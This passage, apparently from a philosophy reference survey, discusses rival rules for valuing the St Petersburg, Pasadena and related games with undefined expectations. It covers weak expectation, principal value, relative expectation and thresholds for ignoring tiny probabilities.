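The same worry arises in a modified Pasadena game. The player loses 1 if the first heads comes on any of the first 20 tosses and wins 2²² if it comes on toss 21, and the later payoffs are unchanged. The weak expectation of this game is about 0.98, but the player will lose 1 on a single play unless the first 20 tosses all land tails, which has a chance of about one in a million.

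A defender of weak expectation can reply that the same complaint applies to ordinary expected value. A ticket that costs 1 unit of value and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 2 million units also loses almost every time, yet most decision theorists would still value it at its expected value. This reply is fair, but the usual argument for expected value starts from axioms about preferences and doesn't involve repeated play. Those axioms don't determine the value of the Pasadena game, so the argument for ln 2 depends much more on the long run.

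Sprenger and Heesen dispute the step from what will very probably happen to what an agent should pay. Someone who pays 0.70 per play will be behind after N plays with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. They argue that this is a reason not to pay 0.70 only if the player may ignore the remaining outcomes, whose total probability is ε. But a player who may ignore outcomes that improbable could ignore only the worst ones, which would leave limited losses, unlimited gains and an infinite expected value. If she ignored only the best ones, the expected value would be minus infinity.

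Sprenger and Heesen think it begs the question to respond that she should ignore the best and worst outcomes evenly, since the choice of what to ignore determines the value. That seems right as a criticism of the betting argument, but the theorem still holds, because ln 2 is the only number that the average becomes increasingly likely to be near.

A related difficulty arises in a single play if we group the outcomes in the way that made the Pasadena game look worse than nothing. Suppose an agent pays 0.60 to play because she values the game at ln 2, and someone then tells her which group the result is in. Every group has a negative expected value, so whichever one it is, she would now pay a little more to get out. Anyone who adopts weak expectation has to accept this or explain why she should ignore the information.

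Sprenger and Heesen themselves propose giving up unbounded value. They treat the payoffs as money and give each agent a utility function that always increases with money but is bounded above and below. They prove that every such agent values the average of N plays at a sum that approaches the weak expectation as N grows. For large N, the average is close to ln 2 with probability 1 − ε, and its utility is then close to the utility of ln 2. If no utility exceeds C in absolute value, the other outcomes can change the expected utility by at most 2Cε, which becomes negligible as N grows.

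Agents may still disagree about the value of a single play. An agent whose utility from x is x/(1 + |x|) would value one Pasadena game the same as a sure 0.29, while an agent whose utility is x/(100 + |x|) would value it the same as a sure 0.68. Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in this disagreement, because the price of one play depends on how much each agent cares about very large gains and losses.

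This explains well why ln 2 looks like the right answer, but it doesn't make ln 2 the value of one play. It also doesn't help an agent for whom value itself has no upper limit, and the six cases are about such agents.

### Principal value

Agnesi meets the truncation condition, since its gains and losses between −n and n cancel for every n. It fails only the tail condition. Easwaran later explored a rule that does without the tail condition, in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). The principal value of a game is the limit of its truncated expectations:

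PV(X) = lim E(Xₙ) as n → ∞.

Agnesi's principal value is zero. Pasadena and Altadena keep the values they had, because a finite weak expectation is always the principal value too.

Dropping the tail condition also removes the link with long-run results. Someone who pays 0.01 per play for Agnesi has a 50.3% chance of being behind after a million plays, the same as after one. The case for valuing Agnesi at zero must therefore rest on something else, most obviously symmetry. A person who takes the other side of the bet faces the same probabilities. If that makes both sides worth the same, and one side's value is minus the other's, both must be worth zero.

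In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham finds principal value plausible and builds on it, partly because it gives the desired verdict in Bartha's problem case, the Arroyo game. But Meacham reports that Easwaran remained agnostic for lack of a principled argument.

Principal value needs a further restriction, as a symmetric version of the St Petersburg game from Vallentyne and Lauwers shows. The player wins 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, and loses the same amounts with the same probabilities. The gains and losses cancel, so the principal value is zero. Adding one unit to every payoff changes the gains to 5, 9, 17, … and the losses to 3, 7, 15, … A cut-off of 16 includes the loss of 15 but not the gain of 17, and the total is −0.19. A cut-off of 17 includes both, and the total is 0.88. As the cut-off increases further, the total keeps jumping between nearly 0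 and nearly 1. The new game therefore has no principal value, even though it always pays one unit more than the original.

This matters because the zero point of a scale of value is often arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so adding the same amount to every payoff may change only the labels. Wilkinson gives a moral example in which the extra amount comes from happy lives in ancient Egypt. The agent can't affect those lives, so it would be absurd if they changed which option is best.

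Easwaran therefore uses a principal value only if it is stable, which means that adding any constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the principal value. This is the case if, for some k > 0,

(n − k) · P(|X| > n − k) − (n + k) · P(|X| > n + k) → 0 as n → ∞.

The Pasadena and Agnesi games pass because both terms tend to the same limit, which is zero for Pasadena and 2/π for Agnesi. In the symmetric St Petersburg game, x · P(|X| > x) drops from nearly 4 to 2 at every power of two, so the difference does not converge.

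Meacham doesn't require stability when the limit is infinite, so the St Petersburg game keeps its infinite value. Wilkinson avoids the restriction by cutting off the tails by probability instead of size. His method removes the best and worst outcomes, with total probability ε at each end, computes the expected value of the rest, and lets ε shrink to zero. The position of zero doesn't affect which outcomes are removed. The symmetric St Petersburg game is then worth 0, its improved version is worth 1, and the Pasadena game is still worth ln 2.

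### Keeping the whole sequence

The truncated expectations of the St Petersburg and Petrograd games both have an infinite limit, so the limits don't distinguish the two games. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord instead keeps the whole sequence of truncated sums and treats it as a number.

Ord uses the hyperreals, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small numbers. Each hyperreal comes from an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for 5, and 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number that Ord calls ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so 2, 4, 6, … stands for 2ω.

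To value the St Petersburg game, Ord adds up the contributions of payoffs no larger than 1, then no larger than 2, and so on. The totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, where the nth total is log₂ n rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω rounded down. This is more than any finite sum but much less than ω. A one-half chance of playing the game is worth half as much.

The order of adding still affects the value, even for the St Petersburg game, whose ordinary expected value is infinite in every order. Adding the terms by toss number gives totals of 1, 2, 3, … and makes the game worth ω. Ord gets the smaller value by choosing to go through the payoffs in order of size.

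Another arbitrary choice arises when two sequences keep overtaking each other. To decide which is greater, one needs an ultrafilter, a rule that specifies which sets of positions count as large. For every set of positions, either that set or its complement must count, and the choices must be consistent. Ord's example is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, … The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the set of odd positions counts as large, and −ω/2 if the set of even positions does. A coin game with these terms would be infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on a choice that has nothing to do with the game. No one can fully specify an ultrafilter, because constructing one requires the axiom of choice.

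Ord responds by treating a comparison as settled only if every ultrafilter gives the same answer. In effect, one option then beats another if its running total eventually stays ahead. This is sensible, but it leaves case B unsettled. Counting payoffs up to 16, St Petersburg includes 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a probability-weighted total of 4. Petrograd includes only 3, 5 and 9, for a total of 3.875, because its next payoff is 17. Counting payoffs up to 17, Petrograd leads by 4.94 to 4. Petrograd falls slightly behind like this at every power of two and moves back ahead at the next integer. An ultrafilter that counts the set of powers of two as large therefore ranks St Petersburg above Petrograd, even though Petrograd pays more however the coin lands.

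Ord acknowledges that adding a fixed amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by a fixed factor, doesn't always change his sums by the same amount or factor. He suggests adding by probability instead, from the worst outcomes to the best. Petrograd would then be worth one unit more than St Petersburg, less an infinitely small amount. He presents this as a promising direction but hasn't yet worked it out in full.

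Ord's other results are close to those of principal value. Agnesi has a mean of zero and an infinite variance of about 2ω/π − 1, and Pasadena's value is infinitely close to ln 2. Russell and Isaacs's objection to putting an infinite price on St Petersburg also applies to his theory. Ord's best guess is that we have to give up the dominance principle behind that objection.

Surreal numbers suit a different problem, in which some outcomes are infinitely valuable in themselves, such as salvation in Pascal's Wager (Chen and Rubio, 2020, *Surreal Decisions*). If such an outcome is worth ω, a coin flip between it and 10,000 is worth ω/2 + 5,000, which is better than a flip between ω and nothing. A 0.9 chance of ω and a 0.1 chance of −ω is worth 0.8ω, whereas ordinary infinity would give ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

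These calculations don't need an ultrafilter, but Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states. The St Petersburg game has infinitely many states and only finite payoffs, so their theory doesn't assign it a value. They expect surreal numbers to help with such games too, once mathematicians have developed the necessary theory of infinite sums.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The table allows infinite values. An agent who accepts only finite weak expectations or principal values gets no answer in case A.

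| Case | Weak expectation | Stable principal value | Ord's sum by payoff size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | St Petersburg | St Petersburg | St Petersburg |
| B | silent | silent | depends on the ultrafilter |
| C | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| D | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| E | Pasadena | Pasadena | Pasadena |
| F | silent | equally good | equally good |

In case D, someone can accept these verdicts even if they deny that options with the same payoff probabilities are always equally good. Meacham lists Lauwers and Vallentyne among those who deny this, and they can still choose Altadena because its weak expectation is higher.

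The verdict in case E is the most disputable. It depends on ln 2 being the value of a single play, and many people will be less confident of that than of any verdict based on dominance. Case F is less worrying, since few people would object to valuing a symmetric gamble at zero.

Case B is the embarrassing one because statewise dominance settles it immediately, while weak expectation and principal value can't rank the two games. They score each game separately, and both scores are infinite. If the agent instead subtracts St Petersburg's payoff from Petrograd's in each state, the result is a sure gain of 1, which is why Vallentyne and Lauwers combine weak expectation with a rule about differences.

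## Relative expectation: comparing options by their differences

A rule about differences appears in Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). Instead of valuing two options separately, the agent subtracts one payoff from the other in each state and takes the expected value of those differences. If state s has probability p(s), the relative expectation of option X over option Y is

RE(X, Y) = Σ p(s) · (X(s) − Y(s)).

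The agent prefers X if the sum is positive, prefers Y if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. As with an expected value, the sum must be the same whatever order its terms are added in. If both options have finite expected values and the choice doesn't affect how likely the states are, RE(X, Y) is X's expected value minus Y's, so the rule agrees with the usual advice to choose the option with the higher expected value.

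In case B, the difference is 1 in every state, so Petrograd's relative expectation over St Petersburg is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. In case C, Altadena's relative expectation over Pasadena is also 1, because the large gains and losses cancel in each state before the differences are summed.

The rule can also rank two options when neither dominates the other. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a version of St Petersburg that pays 1.8 instead of 2 if the game ends on the first toss, and one unit more than the original if it ends later. Neither game dominates, and both have an infinite weak expectation. But the differences are −0.2 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/2, so the new version is better by 0.4. An agent should therefore pay up to 0.4 to swap the old game for the new one, even though infinity plus 0.4 is no more than infinity.

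Comparing differences also helps with more ordinary choices. Hájek and Michael Smithson imagined someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food who thinks either dinner has a small chance of leading to a Pasadena game. Both dinners then have undefined expected values. If the game would pay the same after either dinner, its payoffs cancel when one option is subtracted from the other, and the person can choose the food they prefer. Reinforcement learning similarly uses differential values for endless tasks. These add up the expected differences between the rewards that follow a state and the long-run average reward.

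### When the subtraction fails

The formula gives each state a single probability, so it doesn't apply if the choice changes that probability. Meacham imagines a player who can make a big or a small bet on a friend's coin toss. The big bet wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, while the small one wins or loses 1. If the player makes the big bet, the friend tosses a coin that lands tails with probability 2/3. Otherwise the friend tosses a fair coin. The big bet is clearly better, since its expected value is 2/3 and the small bet's is 0. But heads has probability 1/3 under the big bet and 1/2 under the small one, and the formula can use only one of these.

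Causal decision theorists can avoid the problem by choosing states that the player can't affect, such as how each of the two coins would land if the friend tossed it. Meacham would prefer a rule that doesn't require taking sides on causal decision theory. As it stands, Colyvan's rule can't compare the options in a case where ordinary expected value can.

In case D, a state must specify the results of both coins. Half the time, Pasadena's coin lands heads on the first toss and Pasadena pays 2. The difference in those states is Altadena's payoff minus 2, and the gains and losses from those states alone each have an infinite sum. The relative expectation is therefore undefined, even though Altadena stochastically dominates Pasadena.

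In Case E, subtracting nothing from the Pasadena game's payoffs leaves them unchanged, so the relative expectation has no order-independent total either. This is less of a problem, since it isn't obvious that the Pasadena game is worth playing.

### Matching states and comparing preferences

Colyvan and Hájek returned to the theory in 2016. According to Meacham, they considered a bet that pays $5 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $6 if a die lands on an even number. If the coin's states belong only to one bet and the die's only to the other, the bets share no states in which to subtract one payoff from the other. They suggested matching states that have the same probability. Matching heads with even and tails with odd makes the die bet better by 50 cents. In case D, matching toss n of one coin with toss n of the other again makes Altadena better by 1.

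However, the agent need not describe the bets separately. It could equally well use joint states such as "heads and even", and case D then has no relative expectation. Meacham also points out that the matching fails if one coin is very slightly biased, because the probabilities are then no longer equal.

Bartha's theory of relative utilities measures the strength of one preference against another, without using states. Suppose an agent ranks Altadena above Pasadena, and ranks Pasadena with two units added above both. If she is indifferent between Altadena and an even chance of the other two games, then moving from Pasadena to Altadena is half as big an improvement as moving from Pasadena to the best game. This comparison doesn't require the games to have expected values. But the theory starts from the agent's existing preferences, and Meacham objects that it therefore can't determine what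 she should choose without further assumptions about them. In case E, the theory gives little help to an agent who has no idea whether Pasadena is better than nothing.

### Sorting the payoffs

Meacham's own repair, Difference Minimizing Theory, pairs payoffs by rank. Imagine laying out an option's payoffs along a line from 0 to 1, from worst to best, so that each payoff takes up a length equal to its probability. If X*(t) is the payoff at position t on the line, the value of X over Y is

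∫₀¹ (X*(t) − Y*(t)) dt.

This is the area between the two curves, counted as negative where Y pays more. Sorting pairs bad payoffs with bad and good with good, which minimizes the total size of the gaps. So if any pairing keeps that total finite, sorting does too.

In case D, the two coins no longer matter, because each game's line depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities:

| Position on the line | Pasadena pays | Altadena pays | Gap |
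|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/48 | ever larger losses | one unit more | 1 |
| 1/48 to 1/12 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| 1/12 to 1/3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5/6 to 23/24 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1 |
| 23/24 to 1 | ever larger gains | one unit more | 1 |

Neither the Pasadena game nor the Altadena game has a worst payoff, but each payoff has a definite position when the payoffs are lined up from lower to higher. Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena at every point along the line, so the area between the two games' payoffs is 1 and Altadena ranks higher.

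The friend's coin is no longer a problem either. The big bet pays −2 on the first third of the line and 2 on the rest, and the small bet pays −1 on the first half and 1 on the rest. The big bet's payoff minus the small bet's is −1 over a length of 1/3, 3 over 1/6, and 1 over 1/2. Multiplying each difference by its length and adding the results gives 2/3, which is also the difference between the bets' expected values.

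Sorting alone leaves case E unsettled, because Pasadena's sorted payoffs still have infinite gains and losses. The full theory therefore leaves out gaps larger than n, lets n grow, and uses the limit if it is a stable principal value. When Pasadena is compared with getting nothing, the limit is ln 2. Meacham also covers some cases with no limit. For example, a variant of Pasadena whose truncated totals keep varying between 1 and 2 counts as better than getting nothing, because the totals stay above zero.

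Meacham says that sceptics about principal values can skip these additions and stop at sorting. They would then choose Altadena in case D and have no answer in case E, which seems reasonable.

Even the full theory has trouble when the two games use coins with different chances of heads. If Altadena's coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, the game has a finite expected value close to 1 + ln 2, and the theory still puts it above Pasadena by about 1. If the coin lands tails slightly more than half the time, Altadena's probability-weighted payoffs eventually grow from toss to toss. Its gains and losses then swing the total more and more widely, and the theory doesn't rank the two games. Meacham objected to matching because a tiny difference in probability should hardly matter, but in these games it can matter a great deal.

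Sorting also conflicts with a common judgement about fair bets. Suppose a St Petersburg player can agree in advance to go double or nothing on one extra toss. This bet is fair whatever the game pays. But the combined game pays 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is St Petersburg with the payoff of 2 replaced by 0, so under the theory the bet is a loss of 1 and is forbidden.

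Meacham replies that nobody can trust fair replacements without limit. An agent could replace a sure 1 with a half chance of 2, then replace that 2 with a half chance of 4, and so on. Each step is fair, but after infinitely many steps the agent is certain to get nothing. The reply shows that the judgement must fail somewhere, but not that it fails for double or nothing on St Petersburg. The case that it fails there still rests on stochastic dominance.

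### Keeping the states

Vallentyne and Lauwers subtract payoffs state by state, as Colyvan does, but then take the weak expectation of the differences. In case D, the two games' weak expectations differ by 1, so the average difference over many plays is very likely to be near 1, even though the games use separate coins. In case E, the difference is the Pasadena game, which is worth ln 2 more than getting nothing. The combined rule can also compare two options that are both infinitely valuable. For example, adding Pasadena's payoffs to a St Petersburg game on the same coin makes it better than plain St Petersburg by ln 2.

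When the average difference between two options doesn't approach one number, the comparison uses an interval. If one option is worth between 4 and 5 and another between 2 and 3, the first is better by at least 1 and at most 3. Under this method, the oscillating version of the Pasadena game is worth between 0 and 1.

They tentatively add that no other comparisons hold. If the average difference never becomes likely to stay within any bounds, the options are incomparable. Neither of two St Petersburg games on separate coins is then better than the other, and they aren't equally good either. Adding a million units to every payoff of one game doesn't make it better, because the average difference still isn't likely to stay within any bounds. Petrograd is therefore better than St Petersburg when both games use the same coin, but not when they use different coins.

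Martin Peterson gave another awkward example. Two options are identical except that one adds a St Petersburg game in a state with probability 1/8 and the other adds it in a state with probability 1/4. Vallentyne and Lauwers count these as incomparable too. They hold that a ranking must depend on how the options perform in the long run, but they don't defend this restriction in detail. It is hard to accept that a million extra units makes no difference, and anyone who keeps stochastic dominance must reject the restriction.

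### Starting from axioms

Randall McCutcheon later amended Colyvan and Hájek's version in "How to Co-Exist with Nonexistent Expectations". He aimed for a conservative extension of expected utility theory, one that keeps all of that theory's verdicts and adds others only where it gives none. Such an extension must give a verdict on the friend's coin.

In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) argues that rules like Colyvan's may well be true but make poor starting points, and tries to derive them from simpler principles. His basic theory keeps unbounded value, stochastic dominance and the ordinary sure-thing principle, and assumes that any two options are comparable. It gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Lin violated when she traded St Petersburg tickets. Goodsell proves that the remaining axioms are consistent, so an agent can have unbounded values without giving up stochastic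 dominance or comparability. However, the proof relies on an ultrafilter and doesn't produce a complete ranking that anyone could write out.

The basic axioms require an agent to rank options by expected value if the options have finitely many possible payoffs, but not if they have infinitely many. For example, a game that pays n if the first heads comes on toss n has an expected value of 2, but any finite number of terms adds up to less than 2, and the axioms allow an agent to prefer a sure 2. Goodsell thinks the obvious argument for treating the two as equal would use the principle he has given up. A separate continuity axiom extends the requirement to such games. Under this axiom, if the expected difference between a sequence of options and a limit option shrinks to zero, and every option in the sequence is at least as good as Y, then the limit is also at least as good as Y.

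Goodsell then adds symmetry principles. Adding the same amount to every payoff of two options, or multiplying all their payoffs by the same positive number, should not change which is better. Reversing the sign of every payoff should reverse the ranking. Together with continuity, these principles imply a form of relative expectation that applies to any pairing of the two options' payoffs that preserves each option's probabilities. They also imply that the Pasadena game is exactly as good as a sure payoff of ln 2.

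These principles also turn the symmetry argument for valuing Agnesi at zero into a proof. If Agnesi were better than nothing, reversing the sign of every payoff would make it worse than nothing, and vice versa. But the reversal leaves its payoff probabilities unchanged, so Agnesi is neither better nor worse than nothing. Since any two options are comparable, the two must be equally good.

A similar argument gives a value to a game that has no principal value. The alternating St Petersburg game pays (−2)ⁿ if the first heads comes on toss n, so the running totals of its expected value are −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on. The game is the same as a half chance of −2 and a half chance of playing again with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the game were better than −1/2, the multiplied version would be worse than 1. The whole game would then be worse than ½ · (−2) + ½ · 1 = −1/2, which is a contradiction.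 Assuming the game is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so it is worth exactly −1/2.

Both proofs depend heavily on comparability. Someone who thinks that playing the Agnesi game and getting nothing may be incomparable can accept every other step and avoid the conclusion. The axioms therefore give these games precise values partly because they rule out, by assumption, that the games have none.

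### Do only differences matter?

In its most general form, the idea behind relative expectation is that X is at least as good as Y if and only if the difference X − Y is at least as good as nothing. Equivalently, adding the same thing to both options doesn't change their ranking, so an agent can ignore whatever she already has. Goodsell shows that, given a few weak assumptions, this premise implies the sure-thing principle, and that it implies relative expectation when the difference can take only finitely many values.

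But Seidenfeld and colleagues' argument shows that the premise is incompatible with treating options as equally good whenever their payoff probabilities are the same. Goodsell gives up the general premise and keeps relative expectation as a consequence of symmetry. One reason for giving it up is practical. Suppose an agent can play St Petersburg with the usual coin throughout, or use a spare coin for the first toss. She chooses the usual coin, so nobody tosses the spare. To subtract one option from the other, she must know how the spare would have landed. If it would have landed the same way as the usual coin, the difference is zero. If the two results would have been independent, the difference has no expected value. It seems odd that her choice should depend on this when both options offer the same chances.

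A more familiar complaint is that comparing differences doesn't give single options a price. An agent who uses only Colyvan's formula knows that upgrading from Pasadena to Altadena is worth 1. To price Pasadena alone, she has to subtract a sure sum from it. The result is undefined whatever the sum, so the formula doesn't rule out paying even a million for a ticket.

If an agent may choose either option when the rule doesn't rank them, she can also lose through a series of permitted choices. She may accept a free Pasadena ticket and then trade it for a sure loss of 1, which leaves her one unit worse off than when she started. To avoid this, she must remember what she gave up and refuse anything worse than that.

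The loss of prices is a good objection to Colyvan's original rule but a weak one to comparing differences in general. A price is a comparison between an option and a sure payoff. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that once their rule ranks Pasadena ln 2 above an option that always pays 0, agreeing that this option is worth 0 is enough to give Pasadena a value of ln 2. Colyvan's rule gave Pasadena no price because it required the differences to have a sum that doesn't depend on their order. St Petersburg still has no finite price under any of these rules, but Lin's attempt to bid for a ticket showed that subtraction doesn't cause this problem.

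### Verdicts on the six cases

The table allows infinite relative expectations, which Colyvan's original formula did not. The last column includes Goodsell's symmetry and continuity axioms.

| Case | Colyvan's formula | Vallentyne and Lauwers | Meacham | Goodsell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | St Petersburg | St Petersburg | St Petersburg | St Petersburg |
| B | Petrograd | Petrograd | Petrograd | Petrograd |
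| C | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| D | silent | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| E | silent | Pasadena | Pasadena | Pasadena |
| F | silent | not covered | not covered | equally good |

Case F falls outside two of the theories because they apply only to options whose possible payoffs or states can be listed, and Agnesi has a continuous range. If the theories were extended to cover it, Vallentyne and Lauwers's rule would yield no ranking, because Agnesi has no weak expectation, while Meacham's integral with a symmetric cut-off would make Agnesi and getting nothing equally good.

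The agreement on case B also depends on both games using the same coin. If Petrograd and St Petersburg use different coins, Colyvan's formula and the combined rule of Vallentyne and Lauwers don't rank them. Meacham and Goodsell still choose Petrograd, because it stochastically dominates St Petersburg whether or not the games share a coin.

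## Ignoring extreme payoffs or tiny probabilities

In all six cases, the trouble comes from payoffs that are enormous but very unlikely. Instead of looking for a rule that can handle them, an agent can leave them out. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Capping payoffs.** Any payoff above a ceiling counts as the ceiling.
- **Dropping improbable outcomes.** Any outcome less likely than some threshold counts as impossible.
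- **Stopping at a fixed horizon.** The agent assumes that the game ends after a set number of tosses and pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by then.

Each toss adds 1 to the expected value of the St Petersburg game, so if an agent ignores the extreme payoffs or tiny probabilities, the game's value is roughly the number of tosses that remain.

| Cut | Tosses that count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
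| Drop outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 19 | 19 |
| Stop after 40 tosses | 1 to 40 | 40 |
| Cap payoffs at 2⁴⁰ | 1 to 40 in full, later ones at 2⁴⁰ | 41 |

The first cutoff includes the chance that the game ends on toss 9, which is 1/512, but excludes the chance that it ends on toss 10, which is 1/1,024. With the cap, the first 40 tosses add 40 to the expected value, and the remaining 1/2⁴⁰ chance of winning 2⁴⁰ adds 1.

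These cuts have similar effects on the St Petersburg game only because its largest payoffs are also the latest and least likely. In other gambles, their effects can differ. For example, the cap doesn't change a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5, but an agent who drops improbable outcomes ignores it.

### Reasons for a threshold

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation (translated by Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). Gabriel Cramér instead capped the payoff at 2²⁴ coins, because he said a larger fortune would give him no more pleasure. With this cap, the game was worth 13 coins. His version paid half as much as the one used here, so the equivalent value is 26.

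Bernoulli replied in 1728 that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose, not because huge fortunes are useless to them. But he admitted that nobody could say exactly how small a probability must be to be negligible. Cramer thought his own solution had an advantage here, since he could at least ask himself how much wealth would be enough.

In 1777, Buffon proposed treating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or less as negligible. Mortality tables gave this as the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and Buffon reasoned that such a man pays no attention to that risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this derives how people ought to reason from how they do reason. Risk managers call such cut-offs *de minimis* thresholds, and Martin Smith notes that people commonly ignore small risks in everyday decisions, although expected utility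 theory makes no allowance for doing so.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a more principled argument in 2014. Decision theory already tells agents to ignore outcomes with probability zero. Smith argued that no practical norm can demand infinite precision, so an agent can satisfy this rule by also ignoring outcomes with probabilities close enough to zero. This threshold may vary between decisions. The agent then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, which raises the value of the St Petersburg game in the first example from 9 to 9.02.

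This argument permits agents to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. The encyclopedia points out that an agent could accept it and still pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends the stronger claim that agents should ignore small probabilities, on the grounds that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door".

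Giving small probabilities less weight wouldn't by itself keep the value of every game finite. If an agent squares each probability, the St Petersburg game has a finite value, but a game that pays 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ has an infinite one. Lara Buchak's theory allows weights like these, so she needs a threshold too.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends rounding down on the grounds that evidence is often too coarse to determine a very small probability precisely. This seems right for a stranger's promise of astronomical wealth, but it doesn't help with the games here, because the chance of 30 tails in a row with a fair coin is known exactly.

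### The threshold sets the answer

Choosing a threshold below which to ignore probabilities in effect sets a price for the St Petersburg game. Buffon's threshold makes the game worth 13. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a man of 47 and a man of 37 will die on a given day, makes it worth 17. Monton's threshold of roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion makes it worth 50.

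A threshold also creates a jump in the value assigned to a gamble. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a 1-in-999 chance of winning a million is worth about 1,001, while a 1-in-1,001 chance is worth nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that below the threshold an agent ignores both how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be. The agent would then treat a 1-in-2,000 risk of losing everything as no worse than a 1-in-2,000,000 risk of losing a little.

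Defenders can reply that the threshold is up to each person, like a taste for risk. That is more plausible when people take risks for themselves than when they decide for others. Defenders can also reply that some awkwardness of this kind is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving the night is below 1 in 10²¹.

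"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" proves that every theory must do at least one of three things: recommend giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something much better, sometimes let a slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the payoff, or give up the transitivity of "better than". Ignoring small probabilities means accepting the second. Suppose an agent is certain to live one more year and is offered a series of swaps, each of which offers many more years but multiplies the chance of getting them by 0.999. If the agent maximises expected value but ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, it makes 6,904 swaps and refuses the next one, however many years it offers. Since every theory must accept one of the three options, this sudden refusal isn't a decisive objection by itself. But the agent has still traded a certain year for a 99.9% chance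 of dying that night, which suggests that a threshold this low doesn't offer much protection against giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something better.

### Splitting outcomes

Suppose someone rolls a die after each St Petersburg game, and the roll doesn't affect the payoff. If "first heads on toss 8 and a three" counts as an outcome, its probability is 1/1,536. Ignoring outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000 then removes every outcome after toss 7, and the game's value falls from 9 to 7.

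Counting outcomes with the same payoff as one outcome doesn't reliably fix this, because a die roll that adds between 0.01 and 0.06 to the payoff makes all the outcomes different again, and the value falls back to about 7. In the worst case, the agent ignores every outcome. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a whole number of dollars chosen at random between −1 and some large number. If the largest prize is $9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely outcomes and the average payoff is $4,998.50. The game is clearly worth playing, but the probability of each outcome is below a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

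One could group similar outcomes before applying the threshold, but Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any procedure for deciding which outcomes to ignore leads either to the reckless verdicts that the threshold was meant to avoid or to preferences that go round in a circle. A circle can arise even from a sensible-looking procedure. Suppose an agent who compares two options first merges states whenever neither option's payoff differs between them, then ignores any merged state less likely than 1 in 500. A draw produces a number from 1 to 1,000, and the options are:

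- X pays 10,000 on numbers 1 and 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Y always pays 10.
- Z pays 10,000 on number 1, and otherwise 1.

When the agent compares X with Y, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of exactly 1 in 500. The agent counts that state, so it values X at 20 and prefers it to Y. When it compares Y with Z, number 1 is a separate state, which the agent ignores, so it values Y at 10 and Z at 1 and prefers Y. When it compares Z with X, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because Z pays differently on them. The agent ignores both, so it values Z at 1 and X at 0 and prefers Z.

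### Small risks add up

If each car trip carries a 1-in-5-million risk of death, a driver who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would ignore that risk and leave the seatbelt off. Over 50,000 trips, however, the risk is about 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* therefore treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce the overall risk rather than the risk of one trip.

This is the natural reply, and Nicholas Smith's version of the theory allows it because the threshold can vary between decisions. The agent doesn't have to apply a single threshold that ignores all of half a million independent one-in-a-million dangers, when the probability that at least one occurs is 0.39. But the agent now needs a way to decide which risks to group together. Someone making the last car journey of their life has no later trips to group with this one, and it seems odd that they should have less reason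 to wear a seatbelt than on any earlier trip.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yoaav Isaacs showed in 2016 that Smith's principle, together with a consistency principle that Smith also accepts, sometimes leads an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

### Dominance and cutting the tails

Suppose a lottery has 10,000 equally likely tickets, of which the first 5,000 pay 10 and the rest nothing. Its expected value is 5. Raising the prize on ticket 5,000 from 10 to 1,000 gives a lottery that statewise dominates the original. But the prize of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so an agent with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 ignores it. That leaves 4,999 tickets paying 10, so the agent values the new lottery at slightly less than 5, whether or not it scales up the remaining probabilities, and prefers the original.

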